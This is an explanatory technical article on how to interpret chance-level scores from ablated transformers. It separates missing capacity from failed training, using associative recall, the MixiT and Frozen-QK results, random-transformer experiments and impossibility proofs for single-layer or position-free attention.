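# When an ablated transformer fails to learn: missing capacity or failed training

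## What does a chance score from an ablated transformer leave undecided?

A transformer is a neural network that takes in a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) and, in its most common form, predicts the next one. To find out what a part of the network contributes, researchers often ablate it, which means removing it or holding it at its random starting values, and then measure what the network can still do. In an architectural ablation, they make this change before training the network from scratch. If the network then scores no better than guessing on a task, researchers usually conclude that the task needs the ablated part.

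That conclusion assumes that training would have found a solution if the reduced network had one. The network can score at chance either because no setting of the remaining weights performs the task, or because many settings do and the training run reached none of them.

### The parts of a transformer and their ablations

A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, its embedding, taken from a trainable table. It also needs a positional encoding, because attention ignores token order apart from a mask that hides later tokens. Some models add a trainable vector for each position, while others use rotary encoding, which rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position and requires no trainable weights.

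A stack of layers follows, and each layer begins with attention, the only operation that moves information between positions. For the vector $h_i$ at position $i$, one attention head computes

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_{j\le i} a_{ij}\,W_V h_j,\qquad a_{ij}=\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

The query matrix $W_Q$ turns the current vector into a query, and the key matrix $W_K$ turns the vector at each visible position into a key. Their dot product, divided by the square root of the query dimension $d$, measures how well the two match, and the softmax converts these values into positive weights that sum to one. The network computes these attention weights $a_{ij}$ anew for every input rather than storing them as parameters. The value matrix $W_V$ determines what each position passes on. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) follows attention and transforms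 each position's vector separately. A skip connection adds the input of each of these two operations to its output, and a normalisation step rescales the vectors before each operation. A final matrix, the unembedding, produces a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025) trained three reduced transformers and a complete one, and compared them with an earlier "random transformer" by Zhong and Andreas. The models differ in what training can change.

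| Model | Fixed at random values | Trainable | Do attention weights depend on the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen-QK | $W_Q$, $W_K$ | embeddings, $W_V$, MLPs | yes |
| Frozen-MLP | MLP matrices | embeddings, $W_Q$, $W_K$, $W_V$ | yes |
| MixiT | a mixing matrix in place of the $a_{ij}$ | embeddings, position vectors, $W_V$, MLPs | no |
| Random transformer | everything between embedding and unembedding | embedding, unembedding | yes |

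The attention pattern can still change from input to input when $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are frozen, and it can change over training because training alters the vectors that enter the two matrices. MixiT goes further and combines positions using the same random numbers for every input, which is called fixed token mixing. It has no queries or keys for a rotary encoding to act on, so Dong and colleagues had to give it trainable position vectors instead. The ablation therefore changed both the attention and the position encoding.

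Other ablations remove few or no trainable weights. A network without skip connections keeps all its weight matrices, and one without normalisation loses at most some scaling factors. Either change can still severely impair training.

### Ablation before and after training

The word "ablation" more often refers to an operation on a trained model. Without retraining the model, the experimenter replaces a component's output with zero, its average over a dataset, or its value on another input, and measures how far performance drops.

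The drop in performance can understate what the component did, because later components partly make up for the loss. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) studied this self-repair on a true/false task in four language models. Of 81 downstream units, 68 responded regularly to the amount of signal removed, and 52 of those had already been opposing the signal, so deleting it lifted their opposition. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) used self-repair as a probe and found that, with all weights frozen, removing one circuit made previously weak components causally important. According to *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024), self-repair makes ablation an unreliable measure of a component's role, but it is imperfect enough that the most important components usually still stand out.

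Results from removing part of a trained model don't carry over directly to networks trained without that part. A trained model may fail when it loses an attention head because all its other weights were learned with that head in place. A network that never had the head might have learned another way to do the task. The trained model's drop in performance is therefore evidence about one solution, whereas an architectural ablation is supposed to test whether any other exists.

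### Associative recall and the chance floor

The standard test for such questions about attention is associative recall. The input lists pairs of keys and values, then repeats one key, and the network must return that key's value. If the input is K 3 B 8 T 5 M 1 followed by the query T, the answer is 5. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the network cannot store the answers in its weights. In multi-query associative recall (MQAR), the input ends with several queries instead of one.

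Ordinary transformers solve the task with an induction head, which *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) describes as a pair of attention heads in different layers. In the example, the earlier head copies information from each position to the next, so the vector at 5 also records that T came just before. At the final T, the later head gives most of its weight to the position whose record matches T and copies the 5 there into the prediction. *Latest Exact Match Attention* (2026) shows the circuit especially clearly, in a model whose heads can each attend to at most one earlier position. A softmax transformer trained on the same task used the same mechanism but spread some attention over other tokens. The later head's weights have to depend on the input because the matching key may be anywhere, so recall seems likely to fail under any ablation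 that fixes the attention pattern.

The chance floor is the accuracy of the best guess that doesn't use the ability under test. In the four-pair example it is 25%, because a network that has learned only to output one of the values in the input is right that often without looking anything up. A blind guess from the whole vocabulary is right much less often. With 8,192 tokens, the size that Okpekpe and Orvieto used, it is right once in 8,192 tries, or 0.012% of the time.

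The difference between missing capacity and failed training affects how we should interpret published scores. Okpekpe and Orvieto found that transformers with one attention layer got an average of one pair right per sequence, whether the sequence held 4 pairs or 64 and however wide the network was. They suggest that the networks lacked memory. But a network that answered every query with the same value from the sequence would also get one right per sequence, so the score isn't evidence that the networks looked anything up.

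For the retrieval task of Dong and colleagues the floor takes a short calculation. There are 127 possible values, and each sequence holds $m$ pairs, with $m$ drawn uniformly from 1 to 30. Guessing any possible value succeeds 0.8% of the time. Guessing among those present succeeds with probability $1/m$, and therefore on average

$$\frac{1}{30}\sum_{m=1}^{30}\frac{1}{m}\approx 13.3\%,$$

a little more if the guess exploits repeated values. MixiT's score of 11.24% is fourteen times the naive figure and slightly below the proper floor.

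A network can also pass through more than one level of guessing as it trains. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (2024) tracked a small attention model as it learned facts made of a subject, a relation and an answer. At first, the model's predictions were close to uniform over all answers. Its loss then plateaued at $\log 8$, the value for ignoring the subject and guessing evenly among the eight answers that fit the relation, and later fell to zero. A chance score can therefore come from a network that has the capacity for the task but has so far learned only the easier part, which answers fit each relation.

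### Capacity, trainability and generalisation

Write $\theta$ for the trainable weights of an ablated network, $\Theta$ for all the values they can take at the given size and numerical precision, and $L(\theta)$ for the average loss over the inputs that define the task. Choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ below which the task counts as solved. The network has the **capacity** for the task if

$$\exists\,\theta\in\Theta:\; L(\theta)\le\varepsilon.$$

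Its **trainability** is a probability,

$$p=\Pr\left[L(\theta_T)\le\varepsilon\right],$$

where $\theta_T$ are the weights after $T$ steps, from a stated distribution of initial weights, with a stated optimiser and learning rate. The randomness comes from the initial weights and the order of the data. Capacity belongs to the network alone. Trainability belongs to a network together with a recipe, and a new learning rate can change it. In a model with frozen random weights, capacity may also depend on which random values came up, so a careful claim says whether it holds for one draw or for nearly all.

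Theorists usually call the two properties expressivity and learnability, and they know far more about expressivity. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) compared seven theories of transformer ability with experiments, and only one of the seven concerns learnability. The theories' predictions that a task would be hard were much more accurate than their predictions that a task would be easy. Many of the "easy" predictions rest on weights that a theorist constructed by hand, and training may never find those weights. The survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) also lists connecting formal results to trained models as a central challenge for the field.

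The network may fail in a third way, by fitting its training examples but doing badly on new ones. This generalisation failure shows up only if the experimenter reports accuracy on both.

| Training accuracy | Test accuracy | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| at the floor | at the floor | The network lacks capacity, or training missed a solution |
| high | at the floor | Generalisation failure: training found weights that fit the examples but not the rule |
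| high | high | The network has the capacity, and this recipe can reach a solution |

So the two accuracies can identify a generalisation failure, but when both are at chance they cannot distinguish missing capacity from failed training. Altabaa and colleagues found that their transformers could not fit even the training data for Parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones, and took this as a sign of an obstacle in optimisation. The result suggests such an obstacle but does not establish it, because a network that lacks capacity can also fail to fit its training data. Ruling out missing capacity takes a separate argument, such as a set of weights that solves the task.

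A failure to generalise does not settle the question of capacity either, because the fitted weights may only memorise the training examples while other weights might implement the rule. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) describes a case where other weights did implement it. The task is to decide whether two points in a graph, a network of links, are connected. A transformer with $L$ layers can apply the general method to points up to $3^L$ links apart. When the training set contained many graphs beyond that limit, the models learned a shortcut that failed on new kinds of graph. When the experimenters restricted the training set to graphs within the limit, a standard two-layer transformer generalised, although its capacity had not changed.

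If every training step uses freshly generated sequences from the test distribution, the model has no fixed list to memorise, and this third possibility largely disappears. Many synthetic experiments instead reuse a finite set, such as the 40,000 retrieval sequences that Dong and colleagues trained on.

### One success and many failures

An ablated transformer has the capacity for a task if some setting of its weights solves it, so one successful run is enough to establish capacity. If one run in a thousand solves recall on fresh sequences, weights that solve recall exist for that model size and input distribution. The other 999 runs are evidence about trainability. Failed runs alone can never prove that no such weights exist, because each run explores only a tiny part of $\Theta$.

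Failed runs can still shift the odds. Let $f$ be the probability that all the runs would fail if the network has the capacity. A network without the capacity is certain to fail, so by Bayes' rule the failures multiply the odds that the network lacks capacity by $1/f$. The odds rise a hundredfold if $f$ is 0.01, but only by about 11% if $f$ is 0.9. Experimenters seldom know $f$, and an ablation can also raise it, since the training recipe was often made for the complete network.

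Mamba, a recurrent alternative to attention, struggled with long MQAR sequences in earlier experiments. Okpekpe and Orvieto searched learning rates more finely and found a few runs that solved these sequences at modest widths. Those runs are stronger evidence about Mamba's capacity than all the earlier failures.

A transformer can fail to train even when a larger ablation trains normally. *Legible-by-Construction* (2026) replaced some of a transformer's twelve attention heads with heads of a bounded design. The versions with six and with all twelve heads replaced trained normally, but the version with nine replaced diverged at both 4 and 12 layers. A loss of ability that grows with the number of replaced heads cannot explain this pattern. The 12-layer run with nine heads replaced also kept pace with the healthy runs for about 16,000 steps before its error began to climb, so weights at least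 that good existed and further training lost them.

### The precedents of 2015 and 2016

The best-known case of a network that trained worse than it provably could comes from image recognition. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) compared plain convolutional networks of different depths. It argued that a deeper network can always do at least as well on the training data as a shallower one, because it can copy the shallower network's layers and have each extra layer pass its input through unchanged. This shows that suitable weights exist, but training did not find them. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the 34-layer network had a higher training error than the 18-layer one throughout training, and its validation error was 28.54% against 27.94%.

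The training error was higher, so overfitting could not be the reason. Kaiming He and colleagues thought vanishing gradients were unlikely, since the networks used batch normalisation and the gradients had healthy sizes. The problem remained after three times as many training steps, but adding skip connections with no trainable weights removed it. The 34-layer network's validation error fell to 25.03%, below the 27.88% of an 18-layer network with skips.

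The plain network is an ablated residual network. An experimenter who knew only that the residual network scored 25.03% and the plain one 28.54% might conclude that skip connections compute something the other layers cannot. The copying argument shows that training caused at least part of the plain network's problem. But it guarantees only that some plain weights match the 18-layer network, so whether any reach 25.03% remains open. The 2016 follow-up *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks* found that skips containing a 1×1 convolution gave a higher training loss than skips that pass the input along unchanged, even though the convolution makes the network more flexible and can itself pass its input along.

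Kaiming He and colleagues also found a generalisation failure. Their 1,202-layer residual network had a training error below 0.1% on a small image dataset, but its test error was 7.93%, compared with 6.43% for a 110-layer network. They attributed the higher test error to overfitting.

A year later Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, tried to measure the two properties separately. Recurrent networks read a sequence step by step, and the popular kinds, such as the LSTM and the GRU, contain gates that control what the network keeps. A "vanilla" network has none. Researchers knew that gated networks usually did better, but not whether the gates added computing power or only made training easier. Collins and colleagues had each kind memorise random yes-or-no labels for $b$ random inputs. If a network gets a fraction $q$ of the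 labels right, it has stored

$$I=b\,\bigl[1+q\log_2 q+(1-q)\log_2(1-q)\bigr]$$

bits. (This is capacity in a narrower sense, as an amount of storage.) After an automatic search over hundreds to thousands of training settings per case, all the architectures stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, and the vanilla network slightly more than the gated ones.

On two tasks chosen for being hard to learn, counting parentheses and adding numbers written as text, the ranking reversed, and the vanilla networks took longest. One-layer vanilla networks eventually solved both tasks, so they had the capacity at that depth, but in deeper stacks only gated networks succeeded. With randomly drawn training settings on the parentheses task, training diverged in 18.7% of trials for an eight-layer vanilla network and in 4.0% for an LSTM. Someone who removed the gates and tried only a few settings could easily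 have concluded that the tasks need gates.

The storage figures also come from training, so each is a lower bound on what a network can hold, and better training might have revealed more. Collins and colleagues reran their best settings 100 times and saw no serious deviations, but they would not claim to have trained any of the models perfectly. On the addition task, the vanilla network's best loss was still falling after they had tried more than 2,400 settings.

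## What did freezing attention at random values do to a transformer?

Dong and colleagues, in a study first published as *Attention Retrieves, MLP Memorizes*, tested how much of a transformer's ability depends on training its attention. The network still retrieved values almost perfectly when they froze the query and key matrices, but its accuracy on the same task fell to chance when they fixed the attention pattern itself.

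### How the reduced models mix tokens

In Frozen-QK, the match between positions $i$ and $j$ depends on

$$(W_Q h_i)\cdot(W_K h_j)=h_i^\top B\,h_j,\qquad B=W_Q^\top W_K,$$

and training cannot change $B$. (Rotary encoding also makes $B$ depend on the distance between the two positions.) But training can change the vectors on either side of $B$. Suppose the vector $h_j$ records that a value followed the key T. A query for T will find it if training moves the query's vector $h_i$ towards the direction of $Bh_j$, which makes the product large. In a wide network, a random $B$ sends clearly different vectors to clearly different directions, so each query can favour its own record.

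Dong and colleagues found this kind of solution when they inspected a trained Frozen-QK model, whose two layers had formed an ordinary induction head.

MixiT computes no match at all. Each head in each layer has its own mixing matrix $M$, drawn once at random:

$$\text{out}_i=\sum_j M_{ji}\,W_V h_j,\qquad M=I+W-\bar W,\qquad W_{ji}\sim\mathcal N\!\left(0,\tfrac{1}{nN}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the width of the network, $N$ is the number of positions, $I$ is the identity matrix, and $\bar W$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by the average of its column. Subtracting $\bar W$ makes the weights going into one position add up to one, as softmax weights do, but many of them are negative. Dong and colleagues chose this form so that the vectors of different tokens would not become alike in deep networks.

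The formula also lets little information pass between positions. With a width of 1,024 and 61 positions (enough for 30 pairs and a query), the typical weight on another position is about 0.004, while the weight on a position's own vector is close to 1. Training cannot change these weights, only what the value matrices and later layers do with the result. MixiT has slightly more trainable parameters than Frozen-QK because it uses trainable position vectors instead of rotary encoding.

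### Retrieval and k-hop scores

Two of the tasks, retrieval with up to 30 key-value pairs and k-hop, require the network to look something up in its input. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) designed the k-hop task in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* as an extension of what an induction head does. In the sequence B C A B D A, the last A has one earlier occurrence, which is followed by B, so the one-hop answer is B. For two hops, the network continues from that B. An earlier B was followed by C, so the answer is C. Three hops have no answer, since there is no earlier C. The network receives the number of hops $k$ at the start of the sequence and has to answer at every position.

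| Model | Retrieval | k-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 100% | 99.99% |
| Frozen-MLP | 100% | 99.89% |
| Frozen-QK | 97.01% | 96.73% |
| MixiT | 11.24% | 48.58% |

Frozen-QK lost about three percentage points on each task, and MixiT lost far more. Random guessing scores very differently on the two tasks, so MixiT was less successful on k-hop than its score suggests.

### What a guess would score

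The 13.3% floor for retrieval is the chance of picking the right pair at random. Counting wrong pairs that hold the same value raises it to 14.0%. Returning the most common value in the sequence scores 16.6%. MixiT scored below both 14.0% and 16.6% but far above a blind guess, so it had learned something about which values were present. Its score gives no evidence that it used the keys.

The k-hop floor takes more work. Sanford and colleagues used four symbols and sequences of 100 tokens, including the one that states $k$. They drew $k$ uniformly from 0 to 16, where zero hops means copying the current symbol, and never let a symbol follow itself directly. This last rule makes guessing easier. Suppose the current symbol is A and the one before it is C. Read backwards from that C until an earlier A appears, and let $p$ be the probability that the symbol right after the earlier A is a C. With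 probability 1/3 the A comes at once, and the symbol after it is the C where the reading began. Otherwise the reading has moved to one of the other two symbols, and by symmetry the chance of ending with C is now $(1-p)/2$. So

$$p=\frac13+\frac23\cdot\frac{1-p}{2},\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p=\frac12.$$

A network that only repeats the previous symbol is therefore right half the time on one-hop questions. Each further hop follows the same rule, so the chain of answers returns to the symbol it held two steps earlier with probability one half. The best guess from the last two symbols is the previous symbol when $k$ is odd and the current symbol when $k$ is even. This guess is right 50% of the time for one or two hops, 34% for three or four and 29% for five or six, and its accuracy approaches 25% as $k$ grows. Its average accuracy over all seventeen values of $k$, including the copying task,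 is about 34%.

The floor also depends on whether the score includes positions without an answer. Each hop moves back three places on average, so about a quarter of the positions have no answer. Sanford and colleagues left these out to avoid overestimating their models on large $k$. If these positions are included, a network can recognise most of them from $k$ and the position alone, and the floor rises to about 50%. Dong and colleagues do not say whether they included them.

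MixiT's 48.58% is roughly at the floor if the unanswerable positions are included. If they are excluded, it is about 14 points above the floor, but that would not show that MixiT followed the hops. Sanford and colleagues tested a complete four-layer transformer that answered 39% of the 16-hop questions correctly, while the two-symbol guess gets only 25%. Its attention showed no sign of following the chain beyond the first hop, and they attribute the extra accuracy to what a network can infer when there are only four symbols. Dong and colleagues also used only 100 test sequences, so luck in which values of $k$ came up could move a score near the floor by about two points.

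### Where MixiT succeeded

MixiT did well on other tasks. It scored 100% on decimal addition in networks of 2, 8 and 16 layers, was near perfect on some of the other algorithmic tasks, and classified the sentiment of Yelp reviews well. In the addition task, the digits that belong together can be in the same positions in every input, so a fixed attention pattern can combine them. A review's sentiment depends largely on which words it contains, according to Dong and colleagues, so the network doesn't need to find a particular item.

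The results for predicting ordinary text fall between these cases. On FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, the standard transformer had a loss of 3.05 per token and Frozen-QK had 3.15. This means the frozen model assigned the correct next token about a tenth less probability on average. It also trained 24% faster. MixiT's loss was noticeably worse. Dong and colleagues attribute this to its inability to form induction heads, though they were surprised that it came as close to the standard transformer as it did.

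Based on these results, they propose MixiT as a litmus test for whether a task requires reasoning over the particular input. If MixiT solves a task, the task evidently does not need input-dependent attention. If MixiT fails, that is weaker evidence that the task does need it, because training may have missed a solution that exists.

### The search behind the scores

Dong and colleagues searched the same ranges of settings when tuning each architecture, so they did not simply reuse settings that worked for the standard transformer on MixiT.

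| | Retrieval | k-hop |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rates tried | 0.001, 0.0005, 0.0001 | 0.0005, 0.0001 |
| Batch sizes tried | 256, 512, 1,024 | 128, 256 |
| Training set | 40,000 sequences | 100,000 sequences |
| Learning rate chosen for MixiT | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| Batch size chosen for MixiT | 1,024 | 128 |

On both tasks, the search picked the lowest learning rate available for MixiT. Normally this is a reason to try lower rates, since the best one may lie outside the range. But if every setting scores near the floor, the choice could just reflect small chance differences between them.

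In their direct comparison on retrieval, Dong and colleagues fixed the size at two layers, four heads and a width of 1,024, and tuned only the learning rate for each architecture. They chose this size because it is enough to learn an induction head, which makes it a natural size for the standard transformer. But that doesn't show how large a network with fixed mixing would need to be if it had to solve the task another way.

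The k-hop runs lasted 5,000 steps. With a batch size of 128, MixiT processed 640,000 sequences, which means it went through each training sequence about six times. Sanford and colleagues trained their main models for 100,000 steps on 3.2 million fresh sequences. The shorter schedule was enough for the standard transformer, Frozen-MLP and Frozen-QK, but a network that has to learn a different solution may need more steps.

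The small training set is less likely to be a problem for k-hop. Sanford and colleagues' transformers overfitted with 1,000 training sequences, but with 3,000 they came close to their accuracy on unlimited data.

The appendix of Dong and colleagues' paper lists learning rates, batch sizes and network dimensions, but not the number of random seeds. This omission matters for MixiT because a new seed changes both the starting point of training and the mixing matrices, which stay fixed throughout. A single poor seed could lower MixiT's retrieval score, but its success on other tasks makes it unlikely that random mixing usually prevents training altogether.

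### A transformer with trainable embeddings only

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, had already frozen much more of the network, training only the token vectors, the position vectors and the final matrix. For the retrieval task, their two-layer network of width 1,024 had about 627,000 trainable weights and more than 25 million frozen ones.

They called the retrieval task "needle in a haystack" and used the same numbers of pairs and values as Dong and colleagues. They trained for 10,000 steps with 1,000 newly generated sequences in each, 250 times as many sequences as in the later study. Median accuracy over ten random restarts was 100%. The attention patterns again resembled those of an induction head.

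They also trained the unembedding alone, and separately tested a form of fixed mixing in which each position adds up everything before it. The table shows these results beside those of the random transformer and a fully trained one. The networks with summed inputs had a width of 512, and all the others had a width of 1,024.

| Task | Everything trained | Embeddings and unembedding trained | Unembedding trained | Fixed sum of earlier tokens |
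|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 100% | 100% | 17.7% | 17.67% |
| Decimal addition | 100% | 100% | 27.3% | 26.39% |
| Balanced parentheses | 92.3% | 100% | 92.3% | 97.32% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 100% | 0.4% | not tested |

On balanced parentheses, the fully trained transformer did worse than the one whose inner weights stayed random. The fully trained one had enough capacity, since training could in principle have left its inner weights unchanged and found the same embeddings as the other. Zhong and Andreas suspect that its training settings were imperfect. So freezing part of a network can improve the score if the full network is badly tuned, and bad tuning can also explain an ablated network's lower score.

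The unembedding result has a different explanation. When everything below the final matrix is fixed, the training loss is convex in the remaining weights, so training can be slow but cannot get stuck in a local minimum worse than the global one. The 17.7% on retrieval is therefore probably close to the best a linear readout of those random features can do, and it is only about one percentage point above the 16.6% from always guessing the most common value.

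Transformers with random inner weights did clearly worse than fully trained ones on other tasks. On a test of memorising about 262,000 arbitrary associations, a random transformer of width 128 got 4.5% right, while a fully trained one got 80.5%. On simple children's stories, a random transformer of width 512 had a loss of 2.64, compared with 1.35 for full training. Width also affected retrieval. At width 16, the random transformer scored 7.5% and the fully trained one only 12.0%, so a transformer can score below the floor with nothing frozen.

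Frozen-QK has the same kind of random queries and keys as these networks, but it can also train its value matrices and MLPs. With the same position encoding and random draw, it could implement every solution available to the random transformer. Because these networks succeeded, the three points missing from Frozen-QK's 97.01% more likely come from the smaller training set or the training settings than from a limit on what frozen queries and keys can do.

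### The remaining explanations for MixiT's failure

Frozen-QK learned retrieval with untrained queries and keys, so the task does not require training them. It learned from the same 40,000 sequences as MixiT, so these were probably enough to learn the task, at least for a network that can form an induction head. MixiT had slightly more trainable parameters than Frozen-QK, so a shortage of them cannot explain why it did worse. Its scores on addition also rule out a general failure to train.

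Unlike Frozen-QK, MixiT has attention that does not depend on the input. It also lacks rotary encoding, and its mixing weights are small and partly negative. Dong and colleagues take the lack of input dependence to be the cause, arguing that fixed mixing cannot compute an induction head, but comparing the two models does not separate its effect from those of the other changes.

The change of position encoding is probably harmless by itself. Zhong and Andreas's random transformers used trainable position vectors and retrieved perfectly. Their median accuracy was still 98.5% when the position vectors stayed random and only the token embeddings and unembedding were trained. But these networks had input-dependent attention, so learned positions could still cause a problem when combined with fixed mixing.

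The form of the mixing weights may have had a larger effect. The network that summed all earlier tokens scored 17.67% on retrieval, so a network with fixed mixing can still make the best simple guess. MixiT scored six points lower. A sum makes this guess easy because each occurrence of a value adds the same vector. MixiT's weights differ in size and sign from one position to the next, so two copies of a value can partly cancel, and the network has to undo this before it can tell which values are present. It may not have learned to do so, or may have learned it only for the 40,000 sequences it saw in training. In either case, some of MixiT's shortfall would be unrelated to looking up keys.

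On decimal addition, the network with summed inputs scored 26.39%, while MixiT, which also mixes tokens in a fixed way, scored 100%. The first network's failure therefore doesn't show that addition needs input-dependent attention, or that other forms of fixed mixing would fail too. On retrieval, neither network did appreciably better than guessing. This is consistent with a real limit of fixed mixing, but both networks may also have missed a solution.

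## When is an ablated transformer provably unable to do the task?

Failed training runs cannot rule out a solution, so showing that none exists requires a proof that covers every setting of the weights. The usual method is to find a property that the architecture has whatever its weights are, and then show that no network with this property can perform the task. For example, some change to the input might change the correct answer but leave the network's output the same. If such a proof holds, changing the learning rate or seed, or training for longer, cannot help.

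### Attention without positions or a mask

The cleanest case is an encoder, a transformer without a causal mask, from which someone has removed the positional encoding. Every position can attend to every other, and a token's vector at the start depends only on which token it is. Suppose the same tokens arrive in a different order, so that position $i$ now holds the vector $h_{\pi(i)}$. The attention output at position $i$ becomes

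$$\text{out}'_i=\sum_{j}\operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{(W_Q h_{\pi(i)})\cdot(W_K h_{\pi(j)})}{\sqrt d}\right)W_V h_{\pi(j)}=\text{out}_{\pi(i)}.$$

Reordering the tokens only reorders the terms of the sum, so each token gets the same result as before, now at its new position. The MLPs, normalisation steps and skip connections treat each position separately, so they don't change this. The next layer therefore receives the same vectors in a new order, and the same argument applies to it and every later layer.

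In associative recall, the correct answer depends on the order of the tokens. With the query K, the answer is 3 for K 3 B 8 and 8 for K 8 B 3. Both inputs contain the same tokens, so the ablated network computes the same vector at the query and gives the same answer to both, which must be wrong for at least one of them.

The argument also limits the average score. If the experimenter pairs $m$ different values with the keys at random, each value is equally likely to be the right one given the tokens present. No setting of the weights can then be right more than $1/m$ of the time, which is the accuracy of guessing at random among the $m$ values.

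*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) calls encoders without positional encodings bag-of-words models, because they can use only which words occur and how often. *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information* (Haviv, Ram and colleagues, 2022) reports a perplexity of 147.18 for one trained to fill in missing words, compared with 4.06 for an encoder with trained position vectors. (A model that guesses evenly among four words has a perplexity of 4.) Without position vectors, the encoder has to make the same prediction for every gap in a passage, because each gap starts out as the same mask symbol. This provably makes its predictions worse, but the proof doesn't establish by how much, and poor training may account for part of the 147.

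### How a causal mask breaks the symmetry

In a decoder, a causal mask hides later tokens from each position. The vector at B can therefore include information from A when the input is A B, but not when it is B A. This lets the first layer give B a different vector in the two cases, and a second layer can use the difference.

A one-layer decoder's final prediction still treats the earlier tokens as a bag of words, because the last position attends to all the tokens but their vectors do not yet contain any information about their order. The impossibility proof therefore covers this prediction too, but not a deeper decoder's.

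Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that a decoder without positional encodings can recover each token's exact position in its first layer if the input begins with a special start token. For example, a head can attend equally to all visible tokens, with a value matrix that maps the start token to 1 and every other token to 0. The head's output at position $t$ is then $1/t$, which an MLP can convert to $t$. Later layers can use these positions to make attention depend on the distance between two tokens. Without the start token, attention over a string of identical tokens only averages identical vectors, so the decoder's output is the same at every position, no matter how many layers it has.

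Decoders trained without positional encodings do learn about position. Haviv and colleagues trained decoders with 1.3 billion parameters on the Pile, a large collection of English text. Perplexity was 13.10 without positional encodings and 13.05 with trained position vectors. They also trained small classifiers to predict a token's position from its vector. For the model without encodings, the classifiers did no better than chance at the start of the network, but by the middle layers they were about as accurate as for the model with position vectors. When they shuffled the words before a token, the loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, so the model without encodings was also using word order.

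Kazemnejad and colleagues trained decoders from scratch on ten tasks, such as copying, addition and sorting, with three seeds each. The decoders without positional encodings were perfect or nearly perfect on most tasks at the lengths they had trained on, and they ranked best overall at longer lengths.

Later work mostly agrees about the trained lengths. In *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024), a 1.1-billion-parameter model without position encoding performed about as well as its counterpart with rotary encoding up to the training length, but had problems beyond it. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) traces the position information to similarity between nearby embeddings, a different mechanism from counting.

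*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) argues that a signal of $1/t$ is less useful than position vectors. In its experiments, decoders without positional encodings did poorly on the induction task, even after an extensive search over training settings. The symmetry proof can't explain that failure because it doesn't apply to decoders with more than one layer.

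### One attention layer on the induction task

The induction head described earlier uses two layers. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, proved that a single layer cannot do the same task unless the network is very large. The proof holds for any positional encoding. It shows that if a small one-layer network could do the task, two people could use it to communicate with fewer bits than the minimum they need.

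Alice holds $k$ bits, $f_1,\dots,f_k$, and Bob wants to know one of them, $f_{i^*}$. Alice doesn't know which one he wants and may send him only one message. The message must be at least $k$ bits long. If it were shorter, Alice would send the same message for two different strings of bits, and Bob could not answer correctly for both if he wanted a bit on which they differ.

Alice and Bob can turn their problem into an input for the transformer. They alternate their symbols and put a question mark at the end:

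$$e_1,\,f_1,\,e_2,\,f_2,\,\dots,\,e_k,\,f_k,\,?$$

Bob sets $e_{i^*}$ to a question mark and his other symbols to 0. If Alice holds 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the input is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The induction task is to return the symbol after the previous question mark, which here is 0, the bit Bob wants.

Now suppose a one-layer transformer solves this task, and both of them know its weights. At the final question mark, the output of each attention head is a fraction:

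$$\frac{S_A+S_B}{Z_A+Z_B}.$$

Here $Z_A$ is the sum of the unnormalised attention weights of Alice's tokens, and $S_A$ is the sum of their value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. $Z_B$ and $S_B$ are the same sums over Bob's tokens and the final question mark. In a single layer, a token's weight depends only on the token, its position and the final question mark, so Alice can compute $S_A$ and $Z_A$ without knowing Bob's symbols.

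Alice sends Bob the average $S_A/Z_A$ and the logarithm of $Z_A$. Bob combines these with his own part to get the head's output. The rest of the network works only on that position, so he can compute it himself and read off the answer.

If the network has $h$ heads and width $w$ and needs $p$ bits of precision, Alice's message takes at most $C\,h\,w\,p$ bits, where $C$ is a fixed constant. The message must contain at least $k$ bits, and the input has $n=2k+1$ tokens, so

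$$h\,w\,p\;\ge\;\frac{k}{C}=\frac{n-1}{2C}.$$

The bound does not depend on the size of the MLP, so a larger MLP cannot compensate for a network that is too small in $h$, $w$ and $p$. The argument fails for two layers because the first layer can mix Bob's symbols into the vectors at Alice's positions. Two layers can solve the task with a fixed width and number of heads, and precision that grows only logarithmically with $n$.

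### One-layer recall with and without a convolution

The one-layer transformers of Okpekpe and Orvieto look like an example of this limit. They scored about 2% on MQAR and did not improve with width, even after a learning-rate search at each width. With a short convolution added, the same one-layer transformer scored 99%. The convolution lets each position mix in information from its near neighbours before the network computes the queries, keys and values.

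| Where the convolution acts | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| nowhere | 2% |
| queries, keys and values | 99% |
| keys only | 99% |
| values only | 99% |
| queries only | 2% |

A convolution on the keys can replace the missing first layer. The key vector at a value's position can then also encode the preceding token, so a query can find that position directly. A convolution on the queries does not combine each stored key with its value, and it did not help.

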